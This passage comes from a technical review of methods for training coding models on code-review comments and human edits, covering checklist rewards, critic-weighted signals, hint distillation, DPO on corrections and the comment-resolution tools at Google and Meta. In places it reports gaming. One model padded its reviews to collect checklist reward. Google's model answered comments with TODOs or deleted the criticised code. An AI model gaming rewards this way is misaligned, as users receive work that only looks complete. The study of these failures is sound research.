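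An example from the paper shows the same weakness. The submitted function tests explicitly for `None`, returning a user's record if there is one and an empty record otherwise. The paper's ideal revision shortens this to `return database.get_user(user_id) or {}`. This is probably harmless for user records, but it is the reverse of the timeout repair, and the same change to `read_timeout` would reintroduce the bug. A reward based on comparing text can't distinguish between these cases.

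### Checklists without reviewers' comments

By 2026 some researchers had given up on human comments as training text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider them too noisy and too loosely connected to the code, so in *Sphinx* they use GPT-4o to write new ones. The model first reads a merged PR and writes an instruction that describes the PR's purpose. It then follows that instruction, starting from the original code, and compares its version with the merged code. Finally, it writes up the differences as review comments.

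The differences also yield a checklist, with items such as proper error handling or consistent names. During reinforcement learning, the model writes a review, and its reward depends on how many checklist items the review covers. The reward shrinks if the review is too long. Zhang and colleagues got 41,700 training examples from about 200,000 PRs, each a merged change to a single file. Their benchmark has another 2,500 PRs and scores a model mainly by its coverage of the checklists. A tenth of the score depends on PRs without faults, where the model should make no comment.

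| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning on the written comments | After adding the checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.50 | 24.10 | 25.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 25.19 | 28.38 | 30.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.40 | 41.12 | not tried |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 40% is for GPT-4o, which was never trained with the checklist reward. The larger Qwen model gained 5.0 points, 3.2 from ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8 from the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the checklist with a general verdict from an AI judge, the smaller model still scored 25.12, so the specific checklist items added only about 0.6 points.

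Without the penalty for length, the smaller model covered nearly as much of the checklist (25.35), but its comments became so long that their word overlap with the reference comments fell from 11.5 to 3.3. The model had learned to cover the checklist by writing reviews long enough to mention almost everything, which is a small, clear case of reward hacking. Any reward that counts the points a review mentions will need some protection against this.

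The scores are also partly circular. GPT-4o wrote both the training comments and the benchmark's checklists, so a model can gain by learning what GPT-4o would put in a review. Twenty human reviewers gave 30 of the benchmark's cases a mean opinion score of 4.13, presumably out of five, which is reassuring about the quality of individual cases but doesn't remove the circularity. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a model on the real comments from the same PRs, so their results don't show whether replacing those comments was an improvement.

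This method retains human review only through the merged code, which includes the changes reviewers prompted along with everything else. A checklist for the timeout PR might have three items: zero stays zero, the function's name begins with `read_`, and the function logs the value. If the items count equally, a review that finds only the bug gets a third of the points, while one that misses the bug but asks for the name and the log line gets two thirds.

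*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) uses the same technique for evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compares patches by coding agents with reference patches and writes comments on the differences. For 113 tasks, it wrote 355 comments on the patches by GPT-5.5, 342 on those by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 185 on its own. It may have made fewer mistakes than the other two models, but it may also have been biased toward its own work.

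### Critiques that tests keep honest

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, also use criticism from a model, but let tests decide how much weight it gets. They train a coder and a critic together. For each task the coder writes eight programs, and tests mark each one as a pass or a fail. The critic, which doesn't see the result, writes a short diagnosis and gives the program a score. The coder then learns from a combined signal for each program *i*:

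*Ã*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + α × ρ × *S*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ measures how the program's test result compares with the average of the eight, and *S*ᵢ does the same for the critic's score. The constant α is 0.5, and ρ is the correlation between the critic's ranking of the eight programs and their test results. ρ is high when the critic ranks the passing programs above the failing ones, and its scores then affect what the coder learns. If the critic's ranking is no better than chance, ρ is near zero and the coder learns from the tests alone.

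A Qwen3-8B model trained this way solved an average of 48.3% of problems across six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for one trained with tests only. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real GitHub issues, the rates were 18.3% and 14.6%. The test-only model got twice as many attempts per task during training, so the advantage doesn't come from extra sampling.

Although the critic writes a diagnosis, the formula contains only its score. The coder sees the text later, when the trained system is in use and all the programs it has tried have failed. The diagnosis may still help training indirectly, since Cao and He report that the critic's scores were more accurate when it wrote the diagnosis first. The method therefore shows that a more detailed score helps, but not that the text itself does. When all eight programs fail, their test results don't differ, so the critic's ranking has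 nothing to correlate with. The critic then contributes nothing to the coder's training on that task, though a good reviewer's explanation would be most useful on such tasks.

### Hints as teachers

A score for a whole session doesn't identify which step was wrong, and an agent may take hundreds of steps in a session. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single step using words. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents. It built Composer 2.5, its own coding model, on the open model Kimi K2.5 and released it in 2026.

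The method starts from a recorded session in which one message from the model could have been better. The developers write a short hint and insert it into the text the model sees just before that message. The hint changes the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. The model with the hint now serves as the teacher, and the same model without the hint as the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for that message only. In symbols, the student minimizes

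loss = sum over the tokens of the message of *D*(*p* without hint, *p* with hint)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are the same. The ordinary reward for the whole session continues alongside.

Cursor gives the example of a model that tries to call a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and still finishes the task, so the mistake hardly affects its final reward. A hint that lists the available tools makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely, and the student learns that difference.

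Unlike the other uses of comments, this method mainly changes the tokens that the hint affects. Suppose a model writing `get_timeout` gives `or` a 70% probability after `cfg.get("timeout")`, and this drops to 10% when it reads the hint "0 means no timeout in our config". (These numbers are invented too.) Training pushes the 70% down towards 10%. Tokens that the hint doesn't affect, such as `def`, have a divergence near zero, so their probabilities hardly change. Training doesn't teach the model to copy the log line from the maintainer's patch, because the teacher is the model itself with a hint about zero and doesn't see the patch.

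But the student has to manage without the hint. In the tool example this seems reasonable, because an agent normally gets a list of its tools at the start of a session and only has to pay attention to it. If no file in the project explains what a timeout of 0 means, the student can't discover it by paying attention. It can only learn a habit, such as avoiding `or` with numerical settings or assuming that zero always means "no limit". The first is good practice and the second will cause bugs in other projects. So hints should work best for comments that remind the author of something already visible, and least well for comments that bring in new facts about a project, where a better remedy might be to write the fact down for the agent to read. (Other researchers extract written rules from comments for this purpose.)

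Cursor says it constructed the hints for Composer 2.5, which cover behavior ranging from coding style to communication. They did not come from code reviews. Cursor gives no comparison with a model trained without the hints, and it also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement the hints produced. To use real review comments as hints, a developer would need a recording of the agent's session, because a comment refers to a line in a finished patch, while the hint has to go before the message in which the agent wrote that line. GitHub doesn't store that recording with the comment.

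### Real comments and coding agents

Little public work from 2026 seems to train coding agents on comments from real reviewers. Sphinx and ExecuCritic use models to write the criticism, and Cursor constructs its hints. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for software. They sort the rewards into five types: running the code, similarity to a reference, success in retrieving the right item, test coverage, and preferences. They have no category for written review comments. For fixing issues in real projects, they recommend tests as the main reward wherever tests exist, supplemented by other signals.

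Companies may well be doing more than they publish. The article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. A company with access to its customers' reviews would have commercial and legal reasons not to describe those reviews in detail.

The missing experiment would use agent PRs with real review comments and have the same model revise each patch three times: once with the patch's own comment, once with a comment from another PR, and once with no comment. Researchers would filter all the revisions with the same tests, train a separate model on each set, and compare the models. Any advantage for the model trained on the first set would have to come from what the comments said.

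The choice of tests could spoil even this experiment. The buggy timeout function passed its tests, and so would a revision that ignored the comment about zero. If the experiment uses the project's existing tests for both filtering and final scoring, the three models could score the same even if only one had learned anything about zero. Reviewers are most useful where the tests have gaps, so for a fair comparison someone would have to use the comments to write new tests for the faults they describe.

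## Training experiments with human-corrected code

A fix-up commit contains the repaired code, whereas a review comment describes the fault. With the commit from the timeout PR, a developer has three texts to train on: the task *x* (read a timeout from the settings), the agent's patch *y* (`get_timeout`) and the corrected patch *y*′ (`read_timeout`). In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyze three ways to train on such triples. They intend the analysis for both coding and writing assistants, but their experiments cover only writing.

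### Three objectives from one correction

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to patch *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability given by the model that wrote the original patches, from which training starts.

The simplest option is to imitate the correction by supervised fine-tuning, which maximizes

average of log π(*y*′ | *x*)

To use the agent's own patch as well, Misra and colleagues turn to preference training. They choose a common form of it, direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes the average of

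loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*′ | *x*) / π₀(*y*′ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) ] )

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. Each log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered a patch's probability, and the constant β controls how far the model has to move from π₀ to lower the loss.

The last option ignores what the correction says and keeps only its size, the edit distance *c* between *y* and *y*′. Misra and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. A second model *f* learns to predict this cost from the task and the agent's patch, by minimizing the average of (*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)². Reinforcement learning then trains the coding model on its own new patches to minimize

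average of *f*(*x*, *y*) + β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

where the second term penalizes drift from the starting model. For their proofs, Misra and colleagues make *f* pessimistic. It assumes the highest cost that is consistent with the data, so the coding model can't gain by writing unfamiliar patches whose cost *f* happens to underestimate.

### The preference loss on the timeout function

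Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693, whatever the patches contain. If training raises the log-ratio of the maintainer's function to +2 and lowers that of the agent's function to −3, the maintainer's function becomes about 7 times as probable as before, and the agent's about one-twentieth as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474.

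If nobody edits a patch, *y* and *y*′ are identical and the two log-ratios cancel for any model. The loss stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the model's update. DPO would therefore get no training signal from the 261 PRs that maintainers merged unchanged in Watanabe and colleagues' study. Imitation would use them as good examples, and the cost method would record a cost of zero.

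Some terms also cancel when a patch is edited. A language model computes a text's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so a log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Up to the first edit, both patches contain the same tokens in the same context, so their terms cancel exactly. After the first edit the contexts differ, so the terms may not cancel even where the code is identical. In the timeout PR, the first edit is in the function's name, right after `def`. Both functions later call `cfg.get("timeout")`, but after different text, so DPO can raise the call's probability in one context and lower it in the other, even though the maintainer didn't change it.

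The loss rewards the rename as well as the bug fix. Suppose training raises the probability of `read` after `def` from 5% to 37%, lowers that of `get` from 90% to 4.5%, and changes nothing else. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, so the loss falls to 0.474, as before. But the model is as likely to write `or 30` after either name as it was before training.

More data helps if the incidental edits vary from one PR to the next. But a project's conventions don't vary much, and if its maintainers rename something in every agent PR, the rename will be the most consistent difference in the dataset. A developer who could separate the edits by cause could build a cleaner pair, in which the preferred version keeps the name `get_timeout` and fixes only the handling of zero. Both versions would then have the same name, so the pair wouldn't teach the model to prefer one name over another.

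A low loss doesn't mean that the model will write the correction. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −1 for the correction and −6 for the rejected code give the same 0.474 as +2 and −3, although the correction has become less likely. Even with a log-ratio of +2, the correction may remain very unlikely. If the maintainer replaces the agent's function with her own design, which the model would have produced once in a million attempts, a log-ratio of +2 means that the model now produces it about seven times in a million. Imitation raises that probability directly, but training on unfamiliar code can make the model worse, as it did with the benchmark's solutions in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

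### What edit distance measures in code

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses edit distance as a penalty for writing assistants, because longer edits take the user more effort. Edit distance is a sensible measure of effort but a poor measure of faults in code. Fixing the bug in `get_timeout` takes only a five-character edit, from `cfg.get("timeout") or 30` to `cfg.get("timeout", 30)`, which uses Python's built-in default for a missing setting. Changing `get` to `read` in the function's name takes three characters. Adding the log line takes 35, including its indentation and line break, so by this measure leaving out a log line that nobody requested is seven times as bad as the bug. If no reviewer notices the bug, it adds no penalty at all.

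The details of the measure matter as well. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the agent's response. If a maintainer edits 20 tokens of a 100-token patch, the cost is 0.2. If the agent pads the patch with another 100 tokens that nobody bothers to delete, the cost falls to 0.1. (Another possible reward is how much of an agent's code people keep while they use the product.)

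The distance from a patch that a developer wrote independently would be an even worse training signal. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compares successful patches by five agents with the developers' own fixes, and finds that 43% to 68% of the agents' patches have a different structure. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot with 18 models. The agents changed more lines than the developers, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, 61% of the extra edits added tests and 13% added documentation. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted, so a model that learned to match the size of developers' patches could write fewer useful tests. On average, only 11% of the code in an agent's patch was unnecessary,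 although on another benchmark, DeepSWE, most of the extra edits were code.

### An assumption about how people edit

To prove anything about learning from edits, Misra and colleagues need to assume something about the people who make them. Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a person who receives *y* turns it into *y*′, and let π\* be the ideal model, the one with the lowest expected edit cost after the penalty for drift. The assumption, which they call the balance equation, is

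*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π\*(*y*′ | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

If the ideal model writes the `None` test nine times as often as the `or`, people who receive the `or` must change it to the `None` test nine times as often as people who receive the `None` test change it to the `or`. So the chance that *y* is the original and *y*′ the correction, rather than the reverse, is σ((*c*(*y*) − *c*(*y*′)) / β), where *c*(*y*) is the expected cost of editing *y*. (The paper's formula omits the division by β.) This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind DPO. It justifies using DPO here, even though a person wrote one of the two texts and DPO normally compares two texts written by a model.

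Misra and colleagues also assume that a person has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal response in one attempt.

The main difficulty in code review is that "ideal" describes the model whose patches people edit least, so an ideal model can write a patch with a race condition that reviewers never notice. The balance equation also can't describe people who edit in circles. If one maintainer changes `get_` to `read_`, a second changes `read_` to `load_`, a third changes `load_` back to `get_`, and nobody makes the opposite changes, no ideal model fits all three. The paper gives an example of a user who satisfies both assumptions by ignoring the draft and choosing a response at random, with extra probability on the best one. This proves that the assumptions are consistent, but such a user doesn't behave much like a maintainer repairing a function.

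### How much data each method needs

Misra and colleagues prove bounds that favor different methods in different situations. A model that imitates corrections learns to write what people produce when they edit the original model's patches. Under the assumptions, one round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance to the ideal model. At most a tenth of that distance remains if γ is 0.9, but nine tenths may remain if γ is 0.1, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

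DPO has no such floor because it needs only the direction of each edit. Its data requirement grows with a coverage coefficient, which is large when the trained model writes patches unlike those in the data. The model's errors can be much greater on such patches. The cost method has no floor either, and its proof doesn't use the balance equation. But its data requirement grows with the complexity of the cost function and with the average of (π\* / π₀)² over the original model's patches. If the ideal model always writes a patch that the original model writes once in a thousand attempts, this average is 1,000. The cost method needs more data in this case because it uses costs only for the agent's own patches and doesn't train on the text of the correction.

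| Method | Error that more data won't remove | What raises the data requirement | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the correction | Up to 1 − γ of the original gap | A larger set of candidate models | People correct nearly everything |
| Prefer it to the original | None | Patches unlike those in the data | People correct a little at a time |
| Minimize edit distance | None | A complex cost, or ideal patches the agent rarely writes | Costs follow a simple pattern |

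These bounds give a sufficient amount of data, which may be far more than a method needs in practice. They also assume that the candidate models include the ideal one. The table therefore gives reason to expect certain trade-offs, but experiments are needed to test whether they occur.

### Partial corrections

A maintainer in a hurry may fix the crash and leave the clumsy code around it. Imitation would teach the clumsy code too. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, worked out how to learn from corrections that are better than the original without being the best possible. If *U* is the value of a result to the user, *ȳ* the correction and *y*\* the best result, they require that

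*U*(*ȳ*) − *U*(*y*) ≥ α × (*U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*)) − ξ

If the agent's patch is worth 4, the best one 10 and the corrected one 7, the maintainer has closed half of the gap and α is 0.5. The term ξ allows for corrections that improve the patch less than this or make it worse.

Their learning algorithm gives each feature of a result a weight. After each correction it adds the features of the corrected version and subtracts those of the original. On the timeout PR, the `None` test, the `read_` prefix and the log line would each gain one point, which is the same confusion that DPO has, in a form that is easier to see. After *T* corrections, the average loss of value compared with the best results is at most

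(average of ξ) / α + *C* / (α√*T*)

where *C* is a constant that depends on the features and on the user's true weights. Partial corrections slow the learning down: halving α doubles the bound. The second term still shrinks as corrections accumulate, whereas the first doesn't shrink at all if people keep making harmful edits, so noise and bias part ways here as they did for edit rates.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used a study of 16 students searching with Google to check whether people's actions point towards better results. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then compared the new list with the original using relevance judgments that independent assessors had made. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the others hadn't changed. Code review would need a similar check, since a hasty fix-up commit can break a patch.

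*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Its system samples several responses, shows the user the one it rates highest, receives an improved version and updates itself with DPO. On three non-coding tasks (writing positive movie reviews, summarizing posts and acting as an assistant), it learned faster than the usual method, in which people compare two of the model's own outputs. One likely reason is that the user supplies a better answer that the model might have taken a long time to find by sampling.

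Imitation can also work with partial corrections if the developer repeats it. Misra and colleagues analyze a procedure in which the model is trained on edits to its responses, redeployed, and then trained again on edits to its new responses. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − γ, ignoring the error from limited data. With γ at 0.3, seven rounds reduce the gap to about 8% of its original size or less. But an archive of old PRs supplies data for only the first round, because its corrections apply to the old model's patches.

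### Experiments with simulated editors

Most experiments on learning from edits have used language models as the users. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 edit summaries and emails as a person with fixed tastes, who might want bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a casual tone for reviews of papers. After each edit, their system, CIPHER, records a guess at the preference behind the edit. It then adds the guesses from similar documents to the prompt for the next response, without training any weights. Over 200 rounds, this reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

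Two of the simpler systems in the comparison inferred a single preference for all documents. Both caused more editing on summaries than a system that learned nothing. A coding model that learned the `read_` prefix from one project and used it everywhere could have the same problem.

When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly for an edit, it always made one, even if the response already satisfied the preference, so they added a step in which it first decides whether to edit. They then had three people edit 20 outputs. The three editors left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the outputs from a system that knew the true preference. However, the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply, so the result is weak evidence of how people edit when doing their own work.

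Misra and colleagues then used the same two tasks to train a model. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 32B edited them. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two simulated users. The "strong" user applied every preference at once, while the "weak" user applied only some of them each time, like a maintainer who makes partial corrections. Every test used the strong user, even when the training data came from the weak one. The table gives the average edit distance per response token. Lower is better, and a value above 1 means more edits than the response had tokens.

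| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Worst gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Choice among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

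The imitation results matched the theory's predictions. Imitation helped a great deal on summaries when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. With partial edits, DPO did better than imitation. But after training on the thorough edits to summaries, DPO did worse than the untrained model, which the theory doesn't predict. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the output limit. The researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring, so it isn't clear how much of the bad result the repetition explains.

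The paper proposes two ways of combining the methods. One trains a single model on the sum of the imitation and preference objectives. The other keeps all the trained models and chooses one for each new request, favoring those whose outputs have needed the least editing so far while occasionally trying the others. Misra and colleagues emphasize that this second method had the smallest worst-case gap, but the difference (0.1586 versus 0.1612) is much smaller than the variation between runs. It also wasn't the best method in any of the four settings. Adding the two objectives looks more useful, since it cut the editing of summaries to less than half the amount needed with either objective alone.

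Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost method because it was too difficult to implement, so this comparison has no result for edit distance as a training reward. The simulated users also edited only for taste. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn preferences like the `read_` prefix in the timeout PR, but not whether it can learn to avoid errors like the mishandled zero.

### Training on merged pull requests

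The closest large-scale work on real code trains models to reproduce the merged version of human PRs. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 16.4 million GitHub PRs. They discarded those that were unmerged, seemed to come from bots or changed no real source code, which presumably also removed many agent PRs. Further filtering left 2 million PRs in 12 programming languages. Each training example contains the PR's description, the text of any linked issue and the code before the change. The target is a set of search-and-replace instructions that turn this code into exactly the merged version.

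Zhu and colleagues used these examples for mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 30.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with mid-training and fine-tuning, compared with 17.6% after the same fine-tuning alone. Mid-training on a similar amount of PR data in an older, less filtered format gave 20.4%, so most of the gain depended on how they prepared the data. In a smaller test with Python only, replacing the search-and-replace format with ordinary patches lowered the score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it to 25.7%. *SWE-Edit* (2026) also starts from merged PRs, but uses reinforcement learning. It used about 2,800 PRs to train an 8-billion-parameter model to edit files about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

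These results show that merged code is a good training target, but not how much of its value comes from review, because training uses only the code before the PR and after the merge. To measure what the corrections add, researchers could train one model on the first versions of a set of PRs and another on their merged versions.

### Closed pull requests and missing corrections

Zhu and colleagues filtered out about 4 million unmerged PRs. A closed PR usually has no corrected version, so none of the three objectives applies to it directly. A developer could treat closing a PR as deleting all its code, which would make *y*′ an empty patch. Imitation would then teach the model to submit nothing, DPO would teach it to prefer an empty patch to its own attempt, and the cost method would penalize the longest patches most. The same would happen with a correct patch that a maintainer closed as a duplicate.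 The developer could instead pair the closed PR with a later one that solved the same issue. But the later patch was written separately, so the two may differ in almost every line, and most of the differences won't be corrections.

No published experiment seems to do preference training on real people's edits to agents' code, although a limited search could have missed one. *AgentPack* (2025) comes closest. It collects code changes that people wrote together with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent, and fine-tunes small models on them, including 118,848 examples in Python. The trained models improved clearly on the benchmarks, but the method is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected version of the code. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests how agents respond when a user edits the code they are working on, but the edits are synthetic.

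Part of the explanation may be that public data contain few pairs of an agent's patch and a human correction. Peralta and colleagues found reviewers' commits in 28 of the 364 merged PRs they inspected. At that rate, their full sample of 6,774 merged PRs would contain about 520 such pairs, whereas each of Misra and colleagues' datasets has 10,000 or 20,000 simulated edits. Companies that run coding tools have many more pairs, and Google has reused suggestions that its engineers rewrote.

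## Field trials of models that resolve review comments

Google and Meta have far more comment-patch pairs than the public datasets contain, and both have trained models on them. These models take a reviewer's comment and suggest an edit, which the code's author can apply with a click. Thousands of engineers used the tools in their daily work, so the results show what people did with the suggestions as well as the models' test scores. The models are now old, and people, not agents, wrote most of the code under review. But the companies describe with unusual candor which parts of the review record made good training data.

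### How Google turned comments into training examples

Google's model used the design of T5, an earlier model that turns one text into another. As Frömmgen and colleagues describe it, the input is the code that the reviewer saw, with the review comment inserted as if a programmer had written it there. A line at the top names the task. In this format, the timeout example would look roughly like this:

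```python
# [*] Task: Please fix the code-review comments.
def get_timeout(cfg):
    # [*] 0 means no timeout in our config. This turns it into 30.
    return cfg.get("timeout") or 30
```

The target is the edit that resolves the comment, written as removed and added lines:

```diff
-    return cfg.get("timeout") or 30
+    return cfg.get("timeout", 30)
```

If a file is too long for the model, the system drops the lines farthest from the comment. The same format works for other tasks, because a compiler's error message can replace the comment. Google first trained the model on a mixture of over 3 billion examples, including saved versions of files, renamed variables and repairs to broken builds. About 60 million of these, or 2%, came from code review. Google then fine-tuned the model only on resolving comments, mainly ones that people had attached to particular lines.

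The model gives each suggestion a probability, and the system shows only suggestions above a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineers ran the model on old reviews that it hadn't trained on and found the value that gave them their target precision, the share of shown suggestions that are correct. Their first target was 70%. Early users found this too cautious, so the engineers lowered it to 50%, and people accepted suggestions at the same rate as before. They lowered it again to 40% once reviewers could reject bad suggestions before the author saw them. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) explains that a lower target produces more suggestions, but wrong ones waste developers' time and make them trust the tool less.

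With the 50% precision target, the model made a correct suggestion for over 66% of all test comments (its recall). Precision can't be lower than recall when a model makes at most one suggestion per comment, so precision on this test must also have been at least 66%, well above the target. In the tool's first version, only 34.3% of live comments got a suggestion above the threshold, so live comments seem to have been harder. The engineers had found that predictions were more confident and precise on a test limited to edits that answered a single comment, which may explain part of the difference.

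### The "Done" filter and the noisy clicks

Filtering the training data was one of the most useful changes. At Google, a code author can answer a review comment by clicking a button that posts "Done." When the engineers kept only comments that authors had accepted immediately with this single reply, recall rose by more than 20%, almost as much as the 25% gained by doubling the size of the model.

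The likely reason is that "Done" means the author understood the request, agreed with it and acted on it, so the next edit probably addresses the comment. In a longer thread, the author may have persuaded the reviewer to drop the request, and the next edit may be unrelated to the original comment.

But the filter also changes which comments the model learns from. Authors often answer a question such as "does this field ever become null?" in words, even when it leads to a repair. The remaining data therefore favor direct, uncontested requests over faults that took discussion to identify. Clicking "Done" also doesn't prove that the author fixed the problem, since someone who misread the timeout comment and only documented the 30-second limit could click it too. The size of the gain is uncertain as well, because Frömmgen and colleagues describe their account as a narrative of the tool's development,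 not a full study of each change in isolation.

Other ways of cleaning the data helped less. Removing from the training data any patch that addressed several comments at once did not improve the model, even though such a patch seems a poor example for any one comment. Perhaps the loss of data cancelled the benefit.

Google's engineers considered taking bad examples for a small evaluation set from edits that authors previewed but didn't apply, but found these edits too noisy to use. An author may instead take an idea from the suggestion and type the fix by hand. In the second version of the tool, almost all of these unapplied edits conflicted with newer changes to the code. Preference training that treated them as rejected would teach the model to avoid edits whose only problem was that the code had since changed.

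The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also disappointed the engineers, who found the counts fairly uninformative. Authors rarely clicked thumbs-up, even for edits they applied, and a thumbs-down could mean that either the suggested edit or the reviewer's comment was unhelpful. Reading individual thumbs-down cases did help the engineers find recurring mistakes. Bug reports were more useful because they included the code, the comment, the wrong edit and sometimes an explanation. GitHub (2026) now collects a clearer signal for comments written by Copilot, which a person can mark as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" when resolving them.

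### From comment to applied edit

The first version of Google's tool (V1) ran for three months with half of the company's engineers. Code authors had to click a button to see a suggestion. The second version (V2) shows the suggestion to the reviewer while she is typing her comment. Unless she rejects it, the code author sees it next to the comment. The table shows what happened to all human review comments in each version.

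| Stage | V1, share of all comments | V1, share of previous stage | V2, share of all comments | V2, share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes a confident suggestion | 34.3% | 34.3% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Reviewer accepts it | no such stage | no such stage | 33.1% | 63.6% |
| Author previews it | 10.7% | 31.3% | 10.7% | 34.5% |
| Author applies it | 4.9% | 45.6% | 7.5% | 69.5% |

The 33.1% is probably an error, since 63.6% of 49.0% is 31.2%, and the next row also fits about 31%. The word "accepts" can also overstate reviewers' approval. If a reviewer does nothing, the tool passes the suggestion on and labels it "Reviewed", so some of these acceptances may only mean that the reviewer was busy.

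Weekly rates after the full launch ranged from 5.4% to 7.5%, so the final 7.5% is at the top of the range. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) later reported that engineers use AI help to address over 8% of comments.

The rise from 4.9% to 7.5% doesn't show that the training data improved, because Google changed the threshold, the order in which people saw the suggestions and the way the tool displayed them. The tool originally waited 1.5 seconds after a reviewer started typing before it requested a suggestion. Shortening this wait to half a second, together with a faster response from the model, raised acceptance by 18%. Some reviewers also reworded their comments until the model suggested the edit they wanted.

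The rates also depend on which comments the company counts. Frömmgen and Kharatyan report that about 50% of relevant comments got a suggestion, that code authors previewed about 40% of the suggestions, and that they applied 40% to 50% of those. Multiplying these figures gives 8% to 10% of relevant comments, about twice the 4.9% for V1. Part of the difference is presumably that the V1 figure covers all human comments, not only relevant ones.

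None of these rates measures time saved. Frömmgen and Kharatyan announced a 12-week experiment on productivity across all Google developers, but Frömmgen and colleagues report no result from it. Their figure of hundreds of thousands of engineer hours saved per year is a projection.

### Promises and deletions

Google's model also learned two shortcuts. Sometimes it answered a comment by adding a note to fix the problem later. On the timeout function, it might have written `# TODO: handle zero` and left the bug in place. At other times it deleted large blocks of code around the comment, including the code the reviewer had criticised.

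The model probably learned from past edits to postpone repairs and delete code that reviewers disliked, since engineers sometimes do both. The "Done" filter wouldn't reliably exclude such edits, because an author can write a TODO and then click "Done". Both behaviors resemble reward hacking, but the model was imitating edits and had no reward to exploit.

The engineers blocked both kinds of suggestions in the live tool. They also blocked edits more than five lines away from the comment, which reduced thumbs-down clicks from 8.5% to 6.7% of previewed edits. These filters also block some good suggestions, because reviewers sometimes want the code deleted and the right place for a fix may be elsewhere in the file.

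### Meta's hand-checked pairs

Meta checked its training pairs much more closely. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tool, MetaMateCR. The researchers randomly sampled comments and the patches that engineers had pushed in response, and excluded code changes that had failed a build, a test or an automated style check, which left 5,000 pairs. Two experts then examined each pair to check that the comment was clear and required a code change, and that the patch made the requested change. If a patch addressed several comments, they also picked out the relevant part.

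About 2,900 pairs remained. Even among changes that passed every automated check, two in five pairs were unfit for training. A developer who matches comments with edits by line number and timing can expect a similar problem, and probably a worse one when the code hasn't passed any checks.

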